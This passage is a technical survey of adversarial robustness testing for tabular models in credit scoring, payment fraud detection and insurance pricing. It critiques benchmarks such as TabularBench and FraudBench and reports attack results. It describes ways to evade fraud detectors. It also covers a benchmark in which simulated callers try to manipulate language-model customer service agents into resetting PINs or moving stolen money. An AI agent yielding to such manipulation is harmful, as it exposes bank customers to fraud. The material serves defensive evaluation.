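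The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines the two methods by running CAPGD on every record and then MOEVA only on those that CAPGD failed to break. Simonetto tested all three attacks on five neural networks designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME learns partly by restoring values hidden during training. The table shows the running time of each attack and the models' accuracy on loans that borrowers didn't repay, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

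| Model | Unaltered | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD time | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5 s | 124 s | 83 s |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 s | 50 s | 10 s |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 s | 49 s | 13 s |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 3 s | 60 s | 57 s |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4 s | 68 s | 23 s |

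CAA changed the prediction on every loan that RLN had classified correctly and on about 19% of those that STG had. Of CAA's two components, CAPGD does much better on VIME and MOEVA does much better on TabTransformer. CAA saves the most time where CAPGD is most successful. It takes a fifth of MOEVA's time on RLN but almost as long as MOEVA on STG.

The lack of useful gradients gave tree-based models little protection. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, correctly classified 68.3% of the unaltered defaults. Its accuracy fell to 9.1% when Simonetto attacked it directly with MOEVA, the only part of CAA that can do so. He also created altered records by attacking the neural networks, then tested XGBoost on them. Records from the most effective of the five networks reduced its accuracy to 9.4%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was less accurate on records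 created with the neural networks (5.3%) than under direct attack (22.3%).

### Failed searches and correct flips

A high score under CAA can mean that the search was too short. One of Simonetto's other datasets, CTU, contains network traffic from ordinary users and from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). It has 756 columns and 360 relations, and CAPGD found no valid record that fooled any of the five networks. With MOEVA's usual 100 generations, RLN still classified 94.0% of the botnet traffic correctly. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000.

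The budget can also make a model look robust. Simonetto added artificial rules as a defence. For a pair of columns, he created a new column that is 1 if exactly one of the two values reaches its training average, and 0 otherwise. An altered record had to contain the correct value in the new column. On the small loan network, this lowered MOEVA's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43%. Part of the reduction probably comes from the distance measure. Changing the new column between 0 and 1 uses a distance of 1, five times the budget of 0.2, so the search can't let just one of the two values cross its average. A real applicant has no such limit, because the lender's software would calculate the new column from whatever the applicant submits.

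All of these scores also depend on the oracle's assumption that an altered record keeps its original label, which *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (CAA; Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) states openly. This is usually safe when an image's brightness changes by a few units. It is much less safe for a loan application, because an applicant who really earns more or borrows less is more likely to repay, so a model that switches from rejection to approval may be right. Sharma and Wehrheim's rule for loans even requires that a higher income never lead to a smaller loan, so the same response can pass a directional test and count as a failure under CAA.

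The assumption does hold if the applicant has lied. A forged payslip doesn't change the real risk, so an approval based on it is a mistake. CAA scores therefore make most sense for columns that applicants can misreport and that the lender doesn't verify. A directional relation is the better test for a column that the lender checks against tax records.

The 2023 paper also varies what the attacker knows. The attacker may have full access to the model, only the ability to query it, or no access to it. An attacker without access has all of the training data, part of it, or only similar data from elsewhere. At each of these five levels, the attacker either knows the rules or doesn't, which makes ten scenarios. The figures in the table above assume full access and knowledge of the rules, so they are useful to a bank that wants to know the worst case but overestimate what an ordinary applicant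 could do.

### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, turned these tests into a public benchmark with a leaderboard, as RobustBench had done for images. They evaluated more than 200 models, built from the same five networks with two ways of training and several sources of extra data. Besides LCLD and CTU, the benchmark includes datasets on malware, phishing links and the survival of intensive care patients (WiDS). The table shows the results for TabTransformer.

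| Dataset | Columns | Relations | Unaltered records | Under CAA | Under CAA after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 28 | 9 | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| CTU | 756 | 360 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Phishing links | 63 | 14 | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| WiDS | 186 | 31 | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |

These differences barely showed in ordinary accuracy. On the loan data, the five networks correctly classified between 66.4 and 69.5% of the defaults when the records were unaltered, but between 0 and 53.6% under attack.

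Tests that ignored the rules were misleading as well. For RLN models trained on loan data with various defences, accuracy stayed between 55 and 75% under attacks that ignored the rules, but ranged from zero to more than 60% under attacks that respected them. The scoring method explains much of this gap. If an attack produces an invalid record, the benchmark discards it and counts the original as correctly classified. An attack that produces only invalid records doesn't lower the score, however often it fools the model. A tester could instead count invalid records as successful attacks, but would then report failures on loans that nobody could apply for. Among models without adversarial training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy under the two kinds of attack, so testers couldn't use the attacks that ignored the rules to rank these models by how well they withstood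 the others.

Obeying the rules seems to matter less for training data than for test data. The benchmark's adversarial training uses plain PGD, which ignores the relations, yet it raised TabTransformer's accuracy on attacked loans from 7.9% to 70.3%. CutMix, one of the sources of extra data, creates a row by taking half of the columns from one record and half from another of the same class, so it will often combine one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment. It was still the best source of extra data for robustness in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, more often than some generators that learn how columns depend on each other.

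The benchmark's main score has a serious gap because it covers only one class, which for LCLD is defaults. A model that rejected every applicant would therefore score 100% under any attack. The highest LCLD score in Simonetto's comparison of defences is 100%, for a TabNet model trained on altered and synthetic records. The same network scored 0% after adversarial training alone, even on unaltered defaults, so it predicted repayment for all of them. Neither figure can be interpreted without the accuracy on borrowers who repaid, so readers need the precision and other measures that the benchmark reports separately.

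TabularBench (2024) trains each of its networks on a single dataset. Its results are therefore not evidence about tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and then take labelled rows from a new table as part of their input. MOEVA could test such a model without modification because it needs only the predicted probabilities, while CAPGD would need the gradients. Neither attack alters the labelled rows, which an attacker could also change.

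### A bank's own data

Simonetto did his research with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, and repeated the tests on 1,093,587 of its records. In his thesis, he calls the two classes "accepted" and "rejected" and attacks only the rejected records. Before any defence was added, CAA reduced VIME's accuracy from 73.9% to 8.1% and RLN's from 74.3% to 43.3%. STG's accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%, and STG had also been the most robust network on the Lending Club data.

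Adversarial training worked very well for RLN, which kept 75.5% accuracy under attack. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both classes, barely changed, at 0.415 compared with 0.418. In his summary, Simonetto credits the 75.5% accuracy to adversarial training combined with synthetic data, but his detailed figures show that adversarial training alone achieved it, and that adding synthetic data gave a slightly lower 74.8%.

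The same defence left TabNet recognising only 0.8% of rejected records, even before any attack. VIME also did worse under attack with it, at 1.2%. For STG, adding synthetic data to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 77.4% to 39.2%. These results suggest that a bank has to rerun the tests on its own model, even if a defence worked on public data or on another kind of network.

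The bank's data also show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Two versions of STG had overall accuracies of 66.2% and 66.3%, but the first caught 74.6% of the records it was supposed to catch and the second only 11.5%.

### Ordinary data errors

Most wrong values in a loan file come from human error and faulty software. A corruption test that imitates these errors often needs to include records that break the domain constraints, because faulty imports produce them. Such records wouldn't count in an adversarial test. The best response to an invalid record is usually to stop it before it reaches the model, so the oracle has to accept "flagged for correction" as a right answer.

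Missing values are hard to imitate because an empty field can carry information. LCLD has a column for the share of a borrower's public records that are bankruptcies. If the borrower has no public records, computing the share would mean dividing by zero, so the column contains −1 instead. A test program that fills gaps with 0 would turn "no public records" into "public records, but no bankruptcies", and so test the model on a different borrower. A more careful program deletes the value and lets the lender's own software fill the gap.

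Some unit errors are easy to catch. If someone enters a monthly rate of 1% as 1 instead of 0.01, the formula gives an instalment of about 10,000 on a loan of 10,000, which doesn't match the recorded 332.14. Other errors pass every rule, such as when an applicant who earns 50,000 a year enters a monthly income of 4,167 in the annual income field. The software divides the loan by this figure and records a ratio of 2.4 instead of 0.2. The row is consistent and its values are plausible, but it describes someone far poorer. Only a corruption test shows how much such an error changes the model's decision.

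A category missing from the training data causes a different problem. If the training data contain three kinds of housing and an application lists a fourth, some encoding programs stop with an error and others encode it as three zeros. No training record had that encoding, so the model's response is hard to predict. A tester can add such a category and check which happens. RIME, a commercial testing tool, automates several such checks.

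For all three kinds of error, two numbers are more useful than one average: the share of errors that the lender's checks catch, and the share of the remaining errors that change the decision. A model can look robust on the second measure because the checks remove the difficult cases, and it would lose that protection if someone switched the checks off.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

People write domain constraints by hand and can easily miss some. Simonetto and colleagues give nine relations for LCLD in one place and ten in another. The nine relations they list would allow a borrower with 40 accounts and a credit history of two months. These relations also don't connect the interest rate to the size of the loan, although a lender might well charge more for a larger one. Simonetto and colleagues describe obeying the constraints as necessary for a realistic record, not as proof that the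 record is realistic.

A missing rule makes a model look weaker than it is, because impossible records count as successful attacks. An unnecessarily strict rule makes it look stronger. On the CTU dataset, VIME kept 40.8% accuracy under the CAA attack with all 360 rules in force. Its accuracy fell to 2.4% when Simonetto removed 324 of them, such as the rule that a minimum can't exceed a maximum. TabNet's accuracy was zero in both cases. A tester can leave out one group of rules at a time to see how much a model's score depends on them.

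One reply to the objection is to learn the rules from data. The ranges in LCLD already come from the smallest and largest values in the training records. A program could also propose relations and discard any that genuine records violate. It would soon find that open accounts never exceed total accounts. It would find the instalment formula only if somebody had included formulas of that form among the relations to test.

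Learning rules from data also doesn't separate laws of arithmetic from a lender's current practices. Every loan in the data runs for 36 or 60 months because Lending Club offered those terms. If a lender introduced a 48-month loan, the learned rule would wrongly reject every application for one. A single typing error can also make a rule too permissive, since one absurd income widens the permitted range for everyone.

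Expert review addresses some of these problems. TabularBench's software accepts rules written as readable relations, so a credit officer who doesn't program can check them. The officer can also review a sample of successful attacks and mark the loans that could never exist. Each impossible loan indicates a missing rule, and sampling successful attacks focuses the review on the records that affect the score. It won't reveal possible loans that an overly strict rule has excluded, because those never appear among the attacks.

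A lender testing its own model can avoid part of the problem by altering the application form instead of the finished row. Its software then calculates the instalment and the ratios, so those relations hold. Simonetto notes that attacks of this kind are slow and take a lot of work to adapt to each new field, but a lender already has the software that turns a form into a row. A gradient search would be hard to run through that software, whereas an evolutionary search like MOEVA needs only the form and the model's output.

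## Payment fraud detectors

A payment fraud detector gives each card payment or transfer a risk score as it arrives, and the payment company blocks the riskiest ones or sends them to an investigator. The input is a table row, as in credit scoring, and the model is often a set of gradient-boosted trees. But fraud is far rarer than loan default, and fraudsters, unlike most loan applicants, try to make the model fail.

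In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined how much the measured robustness of fraud detectors depends on the test itself. They repeated the same attacks on the same models, changing only how they treated impossible records and the columns that an attacker can't reach. The table lists their four public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Columns after encoding | Positives | Positives in the test split |
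|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments, Europe, 2013 | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | about 10 |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% | about 410 |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% | about 160 |
| LCLD | Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20.0% | about 5,400 |

A positive is a fraud or, in LCLD, a loan default. The LCLD loans are unrelated to payment fraud, but they come with explicit rules and clearly separate what the borrower controls from what the lender controls. To save computation, Zeng and colleagues sampled 10% of each dataset and kept 20% of that sample for testing. The last column follows from those percentages.

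They tested a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. Each figure is normally the mean of three runs with different random seeds. The main attack was CAPGD, the gradient search with repair used in the credit scoring tests, run here with ten steps and an ε of 0.1. Since the numeric columns are standardised, each value can change by up to a tenth of its column's standard deviation.

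### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Suppose a company processes 10,000 payments, of which 17 are fraudulent. A model that approves every payment has an accuracy of 99.83%. A second model raises 100 alarms and catches 15 of the frauds. It makes 87 mistakes (85 false alarms and 2 missed frauds), so its accuracy is lower, at 99.13%, even though it is the only one of the two that is useful for detecting fraud.

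Accuracy can hide a successful attack in the same way. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on the CCFD payments. Its recall, the share of frauds it catches, fell from 0.92 to 0.56, while its accuracy stayed at 0.99.

Zeng and colleagues therefore use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real frauds, 15% for the second model above. Recall is the share of frauds caught. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the curve plots the two against each other for every threshold. A program approximates the area by ranking all payments from highest to lowest risk score, calculating the precision at each fraud on the list, and averaging the results. If three frauds rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.60.

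A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of positives in the data, so the same score can be strong on one dataset and weak on another. A PR-AUC of 0.2 is no better than chance on LCLD but more than a hundred times the chance level on CCFD. Without an attack, the neural network scored 0.433 on IEEE-CIS, where chance is 0.035, but only 0.308 on LCLD.

### Four protocols for the same attack

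Protocol A does not require altered records to be valid. The attack may change a Visa card, encoded as 1-0, to 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, and any loss of PR-AUC counts.

Protocol B takes the altered records from A and filters out the infeasible ones afterwards.

Protocol C1 enforces the rules during the search by repairing the record after each step. On LCLD, it replaces the monthly instalment with the value from the loan formula. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it makes each category valid again by setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0.

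Protocol C2 multiplies each step by a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per column, so columns with a zero never change. According to Zeng and colleagues, a borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but not credit bureau records or the platform's internal data. A fraudster can choose the details of a payment but not the payment company's own risk features.

One step of C2 is

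xᵗ⁺¹ = R[ Π( xᵗ + m ⊙ Δᵗ ) ]

where Δᵗ is the change that the attack proposes, m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies column by column, Π brings the record back within the budget and R repairs it. C1 is the same with a mask of ones.

Besides PR-AUC, Zeng and colleagues count feasible flips, which are altered records that change the predicted class and satisfy all the domain constraints in force. The table shows the results of CAPGD on the undefended neural network, with feasible flips in brackets. The counts are averages over the three runs, which is why they include fractions.

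| Dataset | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |

On LCLD, the filter leaves 3.7 successful attacks out of some 26,800 test loans. With the same model and budget, the number rises to 2,071.0 when the program corrects the instalment during the search, and to 2,832.3 with the mask. A tester who stopped at Protocol B could easily conclude that the lender's rules protect the model, when in fact the attack rarely produced valid loans.

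The PR-AUC under B is even easier to misread. Zeng and colleagues write that they remove infeasible records before calculating it. But on IEEE-CIS, the share of feasible records under A was zero to three decimals, and the PR-AUC under B equals the value without any attack. These two PR-AUC values also match on Sparkov. The results would be consistent with code that replaces each infeasible record with the original, as TabularBench does. Whether or not the code does this, a high value under B mostly means that few altered records were valid, and Zeng and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness.

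The flip counts give equal weight to an honest payment that becomes flagged as fraud and a fraud that becomes approved. The published procedure doesn't restrict the attack to frauds. A payment company would want a separate count of frauds that turned into approvals.

### Why the mask works in opposite directions

Taking columns away from the attacker weakened the attack on IEEE-CIS, as expected, and feasible flips fell from 93.7 to 4.3. On LCLD, however, feasible flips rose by more than a third.

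Zeng and colleagues also report what share of all flips was feasible, so the totals can be worked out. On LCLD, the 2,071.0 feasible flips under C1 were 73.2% of the total, so there were about 2,829 flips altogether. Under C2 there were 2,832, all of them feasible, so the mask left the attack about as strong as before. C1 repairs only the instalment, and about a quarter of its flips broke some other rule, presumably often because the program had raised the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. C2 keeps the original values in the credit bureau columns, so those rules hold automatically.

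Zeng and colleagues name the loan term as something a borrower can influence, but they list no repair of one-hot columns for LCLD, so it is less clear how every loan kept a valid term.

On IEEE-CIS, the total fell from about 198 flips to 4. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the predictive information in IEEE-CIS is in columns a fraudster can't edit, whereas the loan model relies heavily on what the borrower enters.

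The result is only as reliable as the mask, which uses ones and zeros to mark each column as free or frozen. Many columns in fraud data summarise past behaviour, such as the number of payments from a card in the last hour. A fraudster can't edit that number but can lower it by waiting, and the mask can't represent this partial control. Zeng and colleagues describe their mask for IEEE-CIS as conservative, so the 4.3 flips may understate what a patient fraudster could achieve.

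### Two gaps in the repair

Repairing the categories can also undo the attack's changes to them, which Zeng and colleagues don't discuss. They standardise the numeric columns but describe no scaling of the one-hot columns. With an ε of 0.1, the attack can at most change a Visa card's encoding from 1-0 to 0.9-0.1. The Visa entry is still the largest, so the repair restores 1-0. More steps don't help, because ε always limits the distance from the original record. Switching the card to Mastercard would need an ε above 0.5.

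The published equations and settings suggest that C1 and C2 never tested a change of category on IEEE-CIS or Sparkov, though this is not a finding of the benchmark and the code may differ from the equations. The omission matters most for Sparkov, whose 11 original columns become 75 after encoding, mainly because of the categories. The collapse to 0.005 under Protocol A was probably due in large part to fractional category values, which no real payment can have. A fraudster can, however, switch to another kind of shop, and the 13.0 feasible flips under C2 leave out that option.

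A better test would give categories a budget of their own, such as one change per record, and try each permitted value directly.

The other gap is that Zeng and colleagues describe no final check of the budget. As in Simonetto's version of CAPGD, the repair comes after the budget step and can push a value over the limit. Suppose one standard deviation is 9,000 for the loan amount and 250 for the instalment. An ε of 0.1 then allows changes of 900 and 25. If the attack raises a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months to 10,900, the repair raises the instalment from 332.14 to 362.04, and this change of 29.90 exceeds the limit of 25.

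An overshoot of that size does no harm, because the lender's software would calculate the same instalment, and it would make more sense to apply the budget only to the columns that the borrower chooses. A large overshoot would be more serious, and the LCLD result gives some reason to look for one. When 20% of records are positive, PR-AUC can't fall much below 0.107, its value when every defaulter is ranked below every borrower who repaid. The PR-AUC of 0.105 on LCLD is at that minimum, allowing for rounding and the method of calculation, and it is the same under A, C1 and C2.

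It would be surprising if changes of a tenth of a standard deviation, made only in columns a borrower can influence, could reverse an entire ranking. Publishing the distance between the original and altered records would show whether the changes were that small.

### Anonymised columns and ten frauds

To protect cardholders, the publishers of CCFD used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace almost all of its columns with weighted mixtures of the originals. Only the time and the amount remain readable. The mixed columns have names such as V14, and nobody can write a domain constraint for V14 without knowing what went into it.

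Zeng and colleagues use the dataset as a control. With no rules to apply, protocols A and B should give the same result, and they do. This confirms that the filter doesn't change the score by itself, but not that any of the altered payments could exist.

The CCFD sample used here is a poor basis for comparing models. It contains 28,481 payments, a tenth of the full 284,807, and the test split contains a fifth of those, or 5,696. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, the test split has about ten frauds, and the network had only about thirty to learn from. Since PR-AUC is roughly an average over the frauds, each of the ten contributes up to 0.1 to the score. CAPGD lowered the mean PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598, a smaller drop than a single fraud could cause by moving from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The standard deviations over the three runs were 0.189 before the attack and 0.262 under it, so the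 difference could easily be chance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for such data. Using all of the payments would put nearly a hundred frauds in the test split.

Fok and colleagues did use the full dataset, but their result has other problems. They shifted every column by 2.2 without scaling any of them. In the one altered payment they show in detail, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53, the time increases by 2.2 seconds, and V19 goes from almost exactly 0 to −2.2. They take the small changes in time and amount as a sign that the attack targets the abstract columns. But the attack shifts every column up or down by the same 2.2, which is small only compared with the time of 48,884 seconds. It is also impossible to tell whether any real payment could have these values.

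Their recall figure stops falling at 0.56 however large ε becomes, which they attribute to records that have moved too far from the original data. A logistic regression shouldn't level off like this, because it adds up weighted columns, so a longer step in the same direction always lowers the fraud score further. A more likely cause is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in image attacks. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a fraud probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, the attack leaves that payment unchanged at any ε. If so, the 0.56 figure overstates the model's robustness.

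### Testing trees

CAPGD can't test XGBoost because trees have no useful gradient, so Zeng and colleagues treat the CAPGD rows for XGBoost as results without an attack. They compare models using Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that move the model's score toward the wrong answer. The table shows the PR-AUC under Square Attack.

| Model | IEEE-CIS, A | IEEE-CIS, B | LCLD, A | LCLD, B |
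|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first under protocol A but last under protocol B, where XGBoost ranks first. On LCLD, XGBoost ranks first under A and the ensemble ranks first under B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of protocol can determine which model a company buys or builds.

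The B columns don't show which model would best withstand a realistic fraudster. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scores 0.432 under B, almost the same as its 0.433 without an attack. If the other two models' scores also barely change, the ranking under B mainly reflects ordinary performance. A comparison under C2 would be more useful, but Square Attack ran only under A and B. An evolutionary search such as MOEVA, which stays within the rules and has already broken XGBoost on loan records, could provide that comparison. Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work.

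They checked some of the XGBoost results with a second black-box attack, HopSkipJump, which sees only the predicted class and not the score. The two attacks roughly agree on IEEE-CIS (0.060 for HopSkipJump, 0.037 for Square Attack) and on LCLD (0.185 and 0.179), though HopSkipJump was run only twice on IEEE-CIS and once on LCLD. On CCFD, however, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Having only ten frauds can't account for a gap that wide, and they don't explain it. HopSkipJump ordinarily looks for the nearest successful change instead of working within a fixed budget, so the first thing to check is whether its altered payments stayed within the 0.1 limit.

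Tree ensembles can also be tested with a white-box search, which uses their thresholds instead of gradients. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) works with two such methods. One writes the trees as a set of linear equations and inequalities and uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest change that flips the prediction. The other looks for a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single record could reach and that gives the wrong answer. Both can show that no such record exists within the budget, which random search cannot do. They can be slow, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

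Cascioli and colleagues found that successful changes tend to involve the same few columns. In the two datasets they show as examples, fewer than 10% of the columns appeared in more than 5% of the successful changes. They therefore hold the other columns fixed and remove the branches that the record can no longer reach. If age is fixed at 55, for instance, a split on age has only one possible outcome, so the program can delete the split and the unreachable branch. This made the searches 7.7 times faster on average.

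The same step would work as an attacker mask for a fraud model. A tester could fix the immutable columns, prune the trees accordingly and search what remains. For Cascioli and colleagues, a failed search of the pruned trees proves little, because changing one of the fixed columns might still have worked. If the fraudster can't change those columns, an exhaustive search that finds nothing proves that no attack on that payment can succeed under that mask and budget. The search would still need the domain constraints, but a rule such as "open accounts can't exceed total accounts" is a linear inequality and should be easy to add to the solver's problem.

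### Defences

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences under the strictest protocol available for each dataset. Adversarial training adds records altered by CAPGD to the training data. Input validation caps numeric values at three standard deviations either side of the average before they reach the model. The third defence replaces the neural network with the ensemble.

| Dataset | Protocol | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
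|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | A | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | C2 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | C2 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| LCLD | C2 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On LCLD and IEEE-CIS, the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without one (0.316 against 0.308, and 0.453 against 0.433). Either the training also improved ordinary performance or the attack hardly worked on the new network. If the training only flattened the gradients that CAPGD follows, the network is less safe than it looks, and a black-box attack under the same protocol would show this. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) describes a related method for fraud detection and reports that it can prevent performance drops of about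 30% under moderate attacks, while reducing performance by less than 7% when there is no attack.

Input validation could do little against this attack, because a change of 0.1 standard deviations almost never pushes a value past the limit of three. The values it trims are mostly genuine extremes. Some of these may well be signs of fraud, which would explain why the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov fell below those of the undefended network. The method might still catch cruder attacks or typing errors.

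The ensemble's lead on CCFD amounts to about two frauds out of ten. Its very low scores elsewhere are hard to interpret because it isn't clear which attack produced them. The ensemble contains XGBoost, which CAPGD can't attack, and the benchmark has no C2 version of Square Attack.

### Simulated and real fraudsters

All of these tests start from an existing record and change it, with free access to the model. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, argue that card fraud works differently. Investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so a strange payment succeeds if it passes the automatic checks, and the fraudster doesn't need to stay close to an earlier payment. But each attempt is a real payment with a stolen card, and the bank may block the card. The fraudster also doesn't know the card's history, which the model uses.

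Lunghi and colleagues simulated such a fraudster with reinforcement learning. Their program learned by trial and error from whether each payment was accepted or rejected. It attacked a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a simple rule against extreme values. On simulated card payments, the two models caught 82% and 81% of ordinary frauds.

When the simulated fraudster knew nothing of the customer's or the terminal's history, 80% of its first 300 frauds and 97% of its first 4,000 got past the neural network, compared with 24% and 28% for the random forest. The forest did worse over 4,000 frauds when the fraudster controlled every column, but the fraudster took longer to learn, succeeding in 15% of its first 300 frauds and 75% of its first 4,000. The results for 300 frauds are probably the better guide, since few criminals have 4,000 cards to experiment with. Lunghi and colleagues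 also balanced the fraudulent and genuine payments in their data, so the models had an easier task than a real detector, which has to find a handful of frauds among thousands of payments.

Real fraudsters also adjust to a bank's past decisions, a problem that Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) set out to solve at Amazon in *FraudFox*. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed 16,140 transactions from nine weeks at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. In the eighth week, an unexpected coordinated attack produced 206 low-value frauds. CatBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, missed much of the attack. Periodic retraining raised the share caught by only 9.2 percentage points, because labels arrived two weeks late in the replay. In practice, a company often learns of a fraud only when the customer disputes the payment.

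A language model that compared each transaction with the user's recent ones had a detection rate on the attack 38.4 percentage points higher than CatBoost's, without having seen an example of the attack. On a separate group of 55 high-value frauds, its rate was 16.4 points lower than CatBoost's. Tan and colleagues then added rules to the system. A second language model proposed the rules from past errors, and a fixed program checked them against confirmed outcomes. With those rules, the system beat CatBoost by 41.7 points on the attack and 10.9 points on the high-value frauds. It also blocked more transactions overall, 6.08% compared with 5.00%. Tan and colleagues report the detection rates only as differences from CatBoost's.

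A stress test that alters one row at a time would probably not have predicted the failure in week eight. Fraudulent transactions often look plausible individually but suspicious in relation to the payments before them. To test for this, a program would have to insert sequences of payments into a customer's history and let the company's software recalculate the summary columns.

Some fraudsters avoid the detector by talking to the bank. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, tests customer service agents built on language models. A simulated caller tries to talk the agent into an unsafe action, such as resetting a PIN or moving stolen money. Ten of the 107 tasks resemble a perturbation at a decision boundary, because the request fails only one check, for example by exceeding a cash withdrawal limit by 10 dollars. The four agents handled between 49% and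 65% of the tasks safely. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between them mean little.

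## Insurance pricing and claims models

An insurer may use one model to set premiums and another to check claims. The pricing model estimates what a customer will cost, and the claims model flags filed claims that look fraudulent. The claims model sorts claims into two classes, so a tester can count flips, as with a payment fraud detector. This doesn't work for the pricing model because its output is an amount of money, not a class.

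*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) tests models that predict numbers and notes that adversarial attacks on such models have no formal definition. A classifier's output becomes wrong when it crosses into another class, but a predicted amount has no such boundary. The paper instead measures the gap between predictions and true values after an attack. This measure can miss large changes in insurance premiums.

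### Measuring a change in price

Drivers at a hypothetical motor insurer make 0.10 claims a year on average, and the average claim costs 3,000. The expected cost of a driver, which actuaries call the pure premium, is 0.10 × 3,000 = 300 a year. For drivers under 25, the insurer multiplies this by 1.8, which gives 540.

Unlike a photograph's label, which is the right answer for that photograph, a driver's claims are not the right price for that driver. Suppose that the right annual premium for a group of drivers is 300, and that in a given year 10% of them make one claim of 3,000 each and the rest make none. Even at the right premium, the root mean squared error, a standard measure of the gap between predictions and outcomes, is 900. If a perturbation raised every premium by 10%, to 330, the error would rise only to 900.5, so a change that every customer would notice would barely affect the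 score.

Rare large claims make the problem worse. If one driver in a group of 10,000 causes an accident that costs 300,000, that record alone accounts for more than 90% of the mean squared error. Other error measures give it less weight and can lead to a different conclusion. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained two models to predict health insurance claim amounts. Their gradient-boosted trees and their neural network had almost the same mean squared error (4.86 and 4.88 million), but the average absolute error was 974 for the trees and 548 for the network.

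A tester can avoid these difficulties by comparing the new price with the model's own price for the unaltered record:

|M(π(x)) − M(x)| ≤ τ · M(x)

Here M(x) is the price for record x, π is the perturbation and τ is the tolerance, such as 5%. The test needs no claims data, but someone has to choose τ. In the invented tariff, a driver who turns 25 pays 240 less, a drop of 44%. At a tolerance of 5%, a test that adds one year to everyone's age fails every 24-year-old and passes everyone else. Deciding whether the drop is a fault requires actuarial knowledge. The price is right if claims fall sharply at 25, but if they fall gradually, the insurer overcharges 24-year-olds and undercharges 25-year-olds.

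A tester can record how much predictions change as the perturbation budget grows, instead of setting a pass mark. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) does this for a neural network, XGBoost and a generalized linear model, the traditional pricing method, which adds up one weighted term per factor. It also perturbs numeric and categorical columns separately. The neural network's predictions varied most over the whole range of budgets. These models were classifiers, but the same measure would work for premiums.

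Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, treat smoothness as a practical requirement, partly because a price that changes erratically can be a sign of too little data. They penalise roughness during training by comparing each value of a factor's effect with its two neighbours. A tester could apply the same idea to finished premiums, where f(a) is the price at age a:

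Σₐ |f(a + 1) − 2f(a) + f(a − 1)|

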